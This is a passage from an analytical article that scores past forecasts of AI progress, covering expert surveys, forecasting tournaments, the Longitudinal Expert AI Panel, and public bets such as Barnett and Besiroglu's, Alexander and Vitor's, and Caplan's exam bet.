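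The survey that Epoch AI analysed is a better test of individuals. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were slightly less accurate in forecasting AI in 2025 than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Erdil could expect progress on benchmarks to be as fast as Lifland does, but consider it weaker evidence that human-level AI is close.

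Large minorities in the AI Impacts surveys gave forecasts for human-level AI that are far from the median, and these have not yet been scored. Adamczewski reports the raw answers from 2023. Among those who named years, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 20 years. The most bullish 15% said seven years or less (by about 2030), and the most sceptical 15% said 50 years or more. When he combined the questions about tasks and occupations, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

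When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when such machines would exist, only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". Opinion was so spread out that many respondents must have been further from their colleagues than they realised.

### The thirteen-year fall

Between summer 2022 and October 2023, the date by which the group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance fell from 2060 to 2047. Over the previous six years it had moved by only one year, from 2061. (AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* originally gave the 2022 date as 2059, before small corrections to the data and code.)

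The obvious explanation for the fall is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys, and Anthropic and Google released competing chatbots. The wider sample probably doesn't explain it. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also found that the fall was statistically significant among people who answered by naming years.

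Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved earlier by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Some changes were large, however. AI Impacts reports that the date for automating the job of AI researcher moved 25 years earlier, and that the expected wait for a bestselling AI novel fell by more than half, which moved the expected date to about 2030.

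Part of the 13-year shift comes from the shape of the forecast curve, so it overstates how much the researchers changed their minds. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 forecast, the group's probability rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, but doesn't reach 80% until 2110. On a curve that flat, raising everyone's probabilities a little moves the 50% date by many years. The date for a 10% chance, where the curve is steeper, moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027.

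The fall also changed who counted as a contrarian. Forecasters could gain or lose that label without changing their predictions. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and found a median date of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence. Someone who has predicted 2045 ever since would have agreed with those experts, then been 16 years earlier than the consensus in 2016, 15 years earlier in 2022, and within two years of it in 2023. The comparison with the first survey is loose because Müller and Bostrom asked different people a different question.

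In 2023 the consensus moved towards the bullish dissenters of 2022. This is some evidence in their favour, but it should not count as a win, because the machines they were forecasting had not arrived. If those machines appear in 2070, the 2022 median will have been closer than the 2023 one.

### Wording, non-response and judgement

Answers differed by more than the 13-year fall depending on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues didn't know which version was more accurate, so they weighted both equally. Naming years tends to produce earlier dates, so it was presumably more accurate for the milestones that the 2022 respondents expected too late.

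Whether a forecast counts as contrarian can depend on how the question is asked. Adamczewski gives the example of automating the job of retail salesperson. In the half of the sample that gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. In the half that named years, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier, so the same forecast was sceptical in that group.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes a still bigger difference. The 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. The gap was already there in 2016, when, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports, the median respondent put a 50% chance of automating all labour 100 years away. Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons. Only respondents asked about tasks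 were told to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science, and only those asked about occupations had to think first about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some people may also have given the date when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to consider only what was feasible.

Adamczewski combined the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations and got a median of 2073. Someone who forecasts that year is a sceptic by the question about tasks but a bull by the one about occupations. Adamczewski also found that people had reported the 2047 date for tasks far more widely than the later date for occupations. Forecasters who seem sceptical beside the 2047 figure may therefore be much closer to what researchers said overall.

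Non-response is probably a smaller problem. The response rate was only 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions, including a $50 payment and an invitation that gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The only large bias it identifies that affects dates goes the other way, because people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee and expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than others did. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date, unless respondents also differed from non-respondents in some way that nobody measured.

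The scores depend on judging when AI reached a milestone, and even careful graders can be inconsistent. Alexander marked speech transcription and producing a new view of a filmed scene as achieved when he scored the 2016 survey, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as still open. Using the stricter grades for 2016 would cut the number of milestones that the experts expected later than they happened from six to four.

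The apparent failures are also uncertain because of how "feasible" is defined. A task counts as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, even if no lab has tried. *Angry Birds* may have remained unbeaten because it was hard, or because nobody with enough money cared to try, as with the chess endgame that the programmers of Chaos never attempted. Some forecasts that look too early, including some from the early quarter, may have correctly predicted what AI could do and only overestimated what anyone would choose to build.

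## Tournaments and panels with recorded probabilities

Benchmarks take much of the judgement out of scoring forecasts, because the best published result at the deadline settles the question. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, built a forecasting contest around four of them. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to mislead the software. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind, who earn money for accuracy, predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. They gave full probability distributions, so one can check their confidence as well as their central guesses.

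| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals were well calibrated and the four questions independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so their results weren't independent, and the number of misses alone is weak evidence of poor calibration. The size of the miss on MATH is stronger evidence. The best score in 2021 had been 6.9%, and the forecasters had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025. The record score came out on the day of the deadline, so a delay of one day would have made the forecast look much better.

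The Hypermind forecasters were probably more optimistic than most machine learning researchers, yet they still greatly underestimated progress. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected 52% on MATH by 2025. He had expected slower progress, and he thought the typical machine learning researcher expected even less than he did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless dataset because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Nobody recorded what researchers in general expected on MATH, so the comparison rests on Steinhardt's impression.

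Low pay could explain some of the error. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per person for each year's question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026 with no such limit. The score that AI reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release, so forecasters who looked up how quickly scores on new benchmarks rise might have left more room for a jump.

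Forecasts were more accurate in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result of 86.4% at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd was slightly more bullish than he was and, by his own reckoning, slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again greatly underestimated MMLU. At one point their median was 72.5%, below the 74.2% Steinhardt thought possible by combining the strengths of two existing models. After one large surprise, the Metaculus crowd was about right and a bullish dissenter had little to gain, but this is a sample of only two questions.

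### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons, biological risks or threats to humanity in general. They answered 172 questions about the near and distant future. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-stage process in which teams discussed and refined their members' forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written arguments. For questions that would take decades to settle, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

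According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Three concerned the language benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
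| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If each figure is the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated group's figures should average about 50%, because it would underestimate scores as often as it overestimated them. The experts' average is 30% and the superforecasters' is 12%. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated group would average 30% or less about one time in eight, and 12% or less in under one time in a hundred. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so both results are weaker evidence of bias than those odds suggest. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' average, though it could plausibly explain the experts'.

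In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% by 2024. Minerva, the Google model behind the jump to 50.3%, appeared at about the same time. The superforecasters then raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The experts may have done better partly because more of them had heard about Minerva before they first answered.

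Both groups also seem to have made their ranges too narrow. In August 2023, after GPT-4's release, Steinhardt compared their forecasts for 2024 with those on Metaculus. The superforecasters and the AI experts had each left a 5% chance that the best MMLU score would be above the top of their range. On Metaculus, the chances of exceeding those two limits were now about 50% and 30%, respectively. Steinhardt's own median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, close to the AI experts' 80%, but he had given very high scores a higher probability. He attributed the difference to practice at calibration, because most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

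### The other questions in the tournament

Across all the resolved questions, the experts had no advantage. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters' reluctance to predict dramatic change made their AI forecasts less accurate, but it presumably helped them on other topics, because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen.

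On climate technology, the experts were too optimistic. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the superforecasters were about 30 times too high and the experts 60 times. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, against forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, but both groups expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate, so a general rule of trusting the most optimistic group would have failed.

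The tournament also tested two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either, partly because many of the questions concerned quantities that move slowly. Both groups beat educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the third percentile.

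The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the middle of the field and the top sixth. The median helps because some forecasts are too high and others too low, so many of the errors cancel. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend.

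This is discouraging for contrarians, because most people who depart from the median add error. But taking the median doesn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares. Both groups' forecasts on the AI benchmarks were too low, so someone who expected faster progress could have beaten the median there while losing to it on most other topics.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

Participants disagreed more about AI than about any other subject, especially over the long run. Hadshar reports forecasts for an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile judge, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster expected it in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher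 Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%. Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five answered the second, so replacing a few of them with other experts might have changed the results.

The questions that have resolved so far do little to settle this disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks humanity faces by 2100, so a good record on MATH or hydrogen gives little reason to prefer someone's view of the distant future.

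Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The spread of the superforecasters' answers on the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. The superforecasters had also been further from the truth than the AI experts on all three language benchmarks, so their agreement with one another was not a sign of accuracy.

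The long-run forecasts were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.8% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only 3% that it would do so before 2100, even though the later deadline includes the earlier one. The inconsistency was larger among the AI experts, who gave 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. The 2070 question used the term "transformative AI" for such growth and the 2100 question did not, which may have changed the answers. About 38% of superforecasters also agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% gave it a probability of 50% or more by 2070. As with the AI Impacts surveys, the apparent disagreement between groups depends partly on the wording.

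### A survey of optimists

Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people run by the website AI Digest, which recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Nine in ten expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2040, while the 2023 AI Impacts survey of published AI researchers put the date for a 50% chance of this at 2047. Compared with those researchers, the respondents were a bullish minority, so their forecasts for the end of 2025 test whether such a minority can predict the near future.

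| Benchmark | Latest score before the forecasts | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

RE-Bench is scored on a scale where 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 matches a strong human solution. The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified and too low on the other two benchmarks, so there was no consistent error in either direction. The respondents predicted a great deal of progress in one year, and on the whole they were right.

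The largest error was on Cybench, where forecasts were too low. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts thought that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because skill at hacking would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Epoch AI found that others cited the benchmark's difficulty and didn't extend the existing trend. On SWE-Bench Verified, many expected companies to optimise their models for the benchmark because it featured in so many announcements, and their forecasts were too high.

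The respondents did less well at forecasting OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give non-experts much help in building such weapons. The average Brier score of the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

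They also overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than the rest. The test is not very powerful, because a year is a short time for different views of the future to produce different results. Respondents also had unequal information, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and the organisers took several weeks to update the reference scores. Early respondents might have been working from a score of 55% on SWE-Bench Verified, while later ones saw 71.7%.

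Cotra, who came third in a bullish field, answered about a week before the o3 announcement. She reports in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She felt that in previous years she had made the more common mistake of underestimating benchmark progress, though she had not recorded clear predictions then.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2022 tournament recorded one set of views just before ChatGPT came out. To follow how forecasts change, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it monthly through 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Panelists record their reasons along with their numerical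 forecasts.

The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. In the first three waves, the institute compared types of expert question by question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Despite their reputation, economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people from the industry. The public, however, expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the comparisons.

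One widely repeated figure from those waves, 23%, is the experts' forecast of what share of the panel will say, in 2030, that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress best matched reality. The institute first reported it as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, then corrected its wording after readers pointed out the error. An expert could answer 23% with near certainty or only as a best guess, and in neither case would the expert be estimating how likely the scenario is, so it would be a mistake to score the figure as a probability in 2030.

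The coding forecasts are easier to score, and they proved too low within weeks. In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

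As a reader commented under the institute's article, the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. With such a small set, the model's true success rate on this kind of problem could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%, but even the bottom of that range is slightly above what the median expert expected for 2026. Some of the dissenters look much better. A quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, although superforecasters had been the more sceptical group in 2022. The institute wrote that it looked forward to finding out which panelists were most accurate on such questions and what those panelists believed about other questions.

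Something similar happened with forecasts of the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates it for software tasks. When the panel's eighth wave began on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast, and more than seven months remained for AI to exceed the other two.

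The panel has revised its expectations upwards. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups by about half. Superforecasters were no longer reliably the more sceptical group by spring 2026, when they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did.

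### Todd's ranking

Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's. In his ranking of 18 months of predictions, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

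Todd found that his own forecasts were better than most but usually too low. He had expected AI to reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average for all three groups on the panel. AI had already passed that by the end of 2025, scoring 53% according to Todd and 33% according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The two figures probably differ because they are based on different sets of problems. On FrontierMath, he was again more bullish than most of the panel, yet he expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than the AI Digest's respondents had expected for the end of 2025.

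He blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last or the older one return, so he often chose a figure halfway between. He also thought of benchmark gains as additions when he should have thought of them as multiplications. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the next step of the same size from 10% is to 20%, and he had been inclined to expect 12%. (This can't go on for ever, as no score can pass 100%.)

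Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. He forecast an 80% time horizon of 6 hours at the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and in October he thought this was on track. The panel's experts expected a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, doubling about every seven months. Reaching Todd's 6 hours from the same starting point would require doubling about every four months. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which trend to extend. In the 2022 tournament, extending the trend had also done better than individual judgement.

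Todd's ranking of the company leaders is less secure than the rest. Superforecasters, experts and the public answered the same questions on the same dates, but the leaders mostly made vague public statements. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. He gave no probability, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Todd's rule for leaders is also generous, because it allows a promise to take three times as long as stated. Leaders also have an advantage over the other groups because they see models before release. In the 2022 tournament, one forecaster similarly learned GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, and sat the question out.

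The scoring date also favours bullish forecasters, because several deadlines had not yet passed. When Todd published in October 2026, forecasts of the best benchmark score at the end of the year could have proved too low but not yet too high. His own forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath had already proved too low.

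## Public bets on AI progress

Company leaders' forecasts are hard to score because they rarely come with a probability or a test. A bet provides a test because the two sides have to write down what counts as winning. The sums they risk also imply a minimum probability that each side gives to winning, at least if both are betting to come out ahead.

### What the odds imply

Suppose a person risks $a to win $b and thinks they will win with probability p. Their average gain is

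p × b − (1 − p) × a

which is above zero only if p is greater than a / (a + b). At even odds, that threshold is 50%. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, staked $20,000 against $2,000 from Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. To expect a gain, he had to put the chance of that above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus only had to put it below 91%.

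Long odds therefore reveal much more about one side's beliefs than the other's. Marcus could have thought Brundage 85% likely to win and still taken the bet. Marcus and Brundage warn readers in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The economist Bryan Caplan describes a similar case in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, stands to win $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy by the end of 2044 and lose $1,000 if it doesn't. He only needs to believe that the chance of such a change is better than one in six.

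People can take a bet they expect to lose if the odds are good enough. In 2022 Matthew Barnett, who studies trends in AI, and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu risked $500 to win $1,500 if AI progress was slow up to 2030. In the comments on their offer, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett wrote that he would probably lose the bet, but he took it because he thought his chance of winning was still above the 25% he needed to break even.

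### What the stakes can hide

This reasoning assumes that the bettors care about the money. Marcus and Brundage have both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. If Brundage would be nearly as happy with Marcus's choice as with his own, he has little money at stake in any meaningful sense, and the 91% threshold is weak evidence of his confidence. Losing would still do some harm to his reputation, but nobody can say whether that harm would be ten times what Marcus would suffer if he lost.

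A public bet also brings attention, which may be worth more than $500 to someone who writes about AI for a living. Other bets are partly insurance. A programmer who fears losing work to AI could sensibly bet on fast progress at slightly unfavourable odds, because they would win when they most needed the money.

People who expect AGI soon may see little point in betting on it, since many think that money will then be worthless or everyone will be dead. Commenters raised this when Barnett and Besiroglu found only two takers. One wondered whether forum members who talked about imminent AGI really believed in it. Another pointed out that the 2030 version asked people to tie up $1,500 for almost eight years to win $500, a return of less than 4% a year even if they were certain to win. These poor terms explain the lack of interest at least as well as insincerity does.

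In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes a bet in which the optimist pays in advance, because the pessimist could not collect after the world ended. The pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world survives. Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and it runs until 1 January 2030.

For the pessimist, though, this is much like a loan. Suppose someone receives $1,000 now and owes $2,000 in five years. If they borrowed the money at 10% interest instead, they would owe about $1,610. Nobody would collect either debt if the world ended, so the loan is better however likely the pessimist thinks doom is. Taking the bet may show only that a person can't borrow at a lower rate. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027*, someone asks about cheaper loans and is told that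 only loans backed by cryptocurrency are available, at about 10%.

Daniel Kokotajlo looked for something other than money to bet with. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, posted as kokotajlod (2020), he suggested paying sceptics immediately in return for a promise that, if they later came round to his view, they would publicly admit he had been right. He also considered paying them for a two-hour conversation.

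### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven conditions

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu replied to a post on the forum LessWrong that put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven events would happen, either by 1 January 2026 at even odds or by 1 January 2030 at three to one in their favour.

Forum member Tomás B. took the first version for $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, risking $1,500 to win $500, a bet worth taking only if he was at least 75% confident of winning. Critics noted that the offer didn't really contradict the post, because someone can give dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2029 without thinking that two of these milestones are more likely than not by 2026.

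Barnett later went through the conditions one by one and was shocked at how poor most of them were.

| Condition | Barnett's view in hindsight |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Random guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run that uses over 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion of computing | Easily met by 2026 if computing kept doubling every six months |
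| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a coding benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass its tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that does the dishes reliably at close to human speed | Still hard, as he had thought |
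| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in their lives, so the bar was low |

He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH and looked through the problems only after Minerva's record score. He then lowered his estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50% and the 2030 bet to 25%. He also discovered that the earlier record, which had made the benchmark look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a model that was by then old and small.

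Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Both paid what they owed. One of the winners accepted the money on condition that he could return it if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor", and promised to spend it on equipment for AI safety research.

Neither man had clearly lost when he conceded. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but that doesn't show that it passed 80% on each of the 57 subjects. A mathematical version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 90% on MATH in May 2024. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that another Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. If no system met another condition sooner, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the 2026 bet that July, less than six months before the deadline. The losing side could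 also have disputed the MATH score, because the terms excluded models that had trained on the test problems and researchers have suspected that such problems leaked into training data.

The market did not think it would be close. In early 2025, before the Olympiad, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* gave them an 8% chance. (Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money.)

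The takers were bullish by the standards of the time, since the Hypermind forecasters had expected AI to reach only 52% on MATH by 2025. But the result was weaker evidence about AGI than the takers might have hoped. Between 2021 and 2023, Barnett's median date for AI that does very well on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. When a commenter argued that his concession should make him expect dangerous AI by 2029, Barnett disagreed, because he had always thought there was a large gap between benchmark scores and economic change.

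### Alexander and Vitor on image generators

In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw every object in a complicated request but tended to combine them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog that he expected a few months of research to fix such problems. Many of his readers thought this was far too optimistic. A commenter named Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 made these mistakes because it had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving them might be as hard as building human-level AI.

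Alexander and his opponent bet $100 at even odds, on terms given in Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). On 1 June 2025, the best image generator would draw ten pictures for each of five requests. One request was for a stained-glass scene in a library where a raven perches on a woman's shoulder with a key in its beak. Alexander would win if, for three of the five requests, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

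Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won because, in his view, Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. His readers objected so strongly that Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff judge the pictures. The staff accepted only the cat, because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

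| Date | Best model tested | Requests met | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Chen's staff |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing |

Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast of "a few months" was wrong. Even by his own grading, it took about two and a half years. Later forecasters were also too optimistic. A prediction market gave a 62% chance that Chen would find in Alexander's favour for 2023, and some of its users were furious when he didn't. Without an outside judge, the three-year forecast would have been recorded as coming true in three months.

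Vitor's broader claim is harder to settle. ChatGPT 4o met all five requests on the first attempt, so the requests they had agreed to test did not require human-level AI. Alexander then tried a longer request, for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, and the model got it wrong. He attributes this to a limit on how much the model can keep track of at once, but someone on Vitor's side could call it the same failure on a harder request.

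### Caplan's economics exams

Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had won every public bet he had settled in nearly two decades. In late 2022 ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria.

Barnett took the other side in January 2023. Each staked $500, and Barnett paid his in advance. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing, which gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A− on at least five. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out a flawed exam.

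GPT-4 soon took the original exam. Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. An A started at 60. GPT-4 still lost seven of the ten marks on a question about licensing car mechanics that needed only supply and demand. Barnett had graded the same exam separately and also gave it an A in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, but wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 was good enough to win the bet.

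Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an A and a B were equally likely on each exam in 2029, an AI would get at least five As out of six only 11% of the time, so he must have thought a bet at even odds was excellent. Three months into the six-year bet, he wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me," and put his chance of winning, by luck, at 10–15%.

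Caplan wondered whether GPT-4 had seen his blog post about the first exam, so he tried it on one for a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the highest score in the class. Caplan did not concede the bet in March 2023, partly because inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. By early 2025, Manifold traders put his chance of winning at 7%. The bet is formally open for another two years, but it's very hard to see how he wins it.

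Barnett took the sceptical side of the 2022 bet but the optimistic side of this one, partly because he had changed his mind and partly because his opponents were different. Someone who expected AI to transform the world in the 2040s was cautious by LessWrong's standards but wildly optimistic compared with Caplan. Besiroglu has since switched to the optimistic side too. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* lists Besiroglu's bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt that AI will soon write first-rate papers in number theory.

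### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

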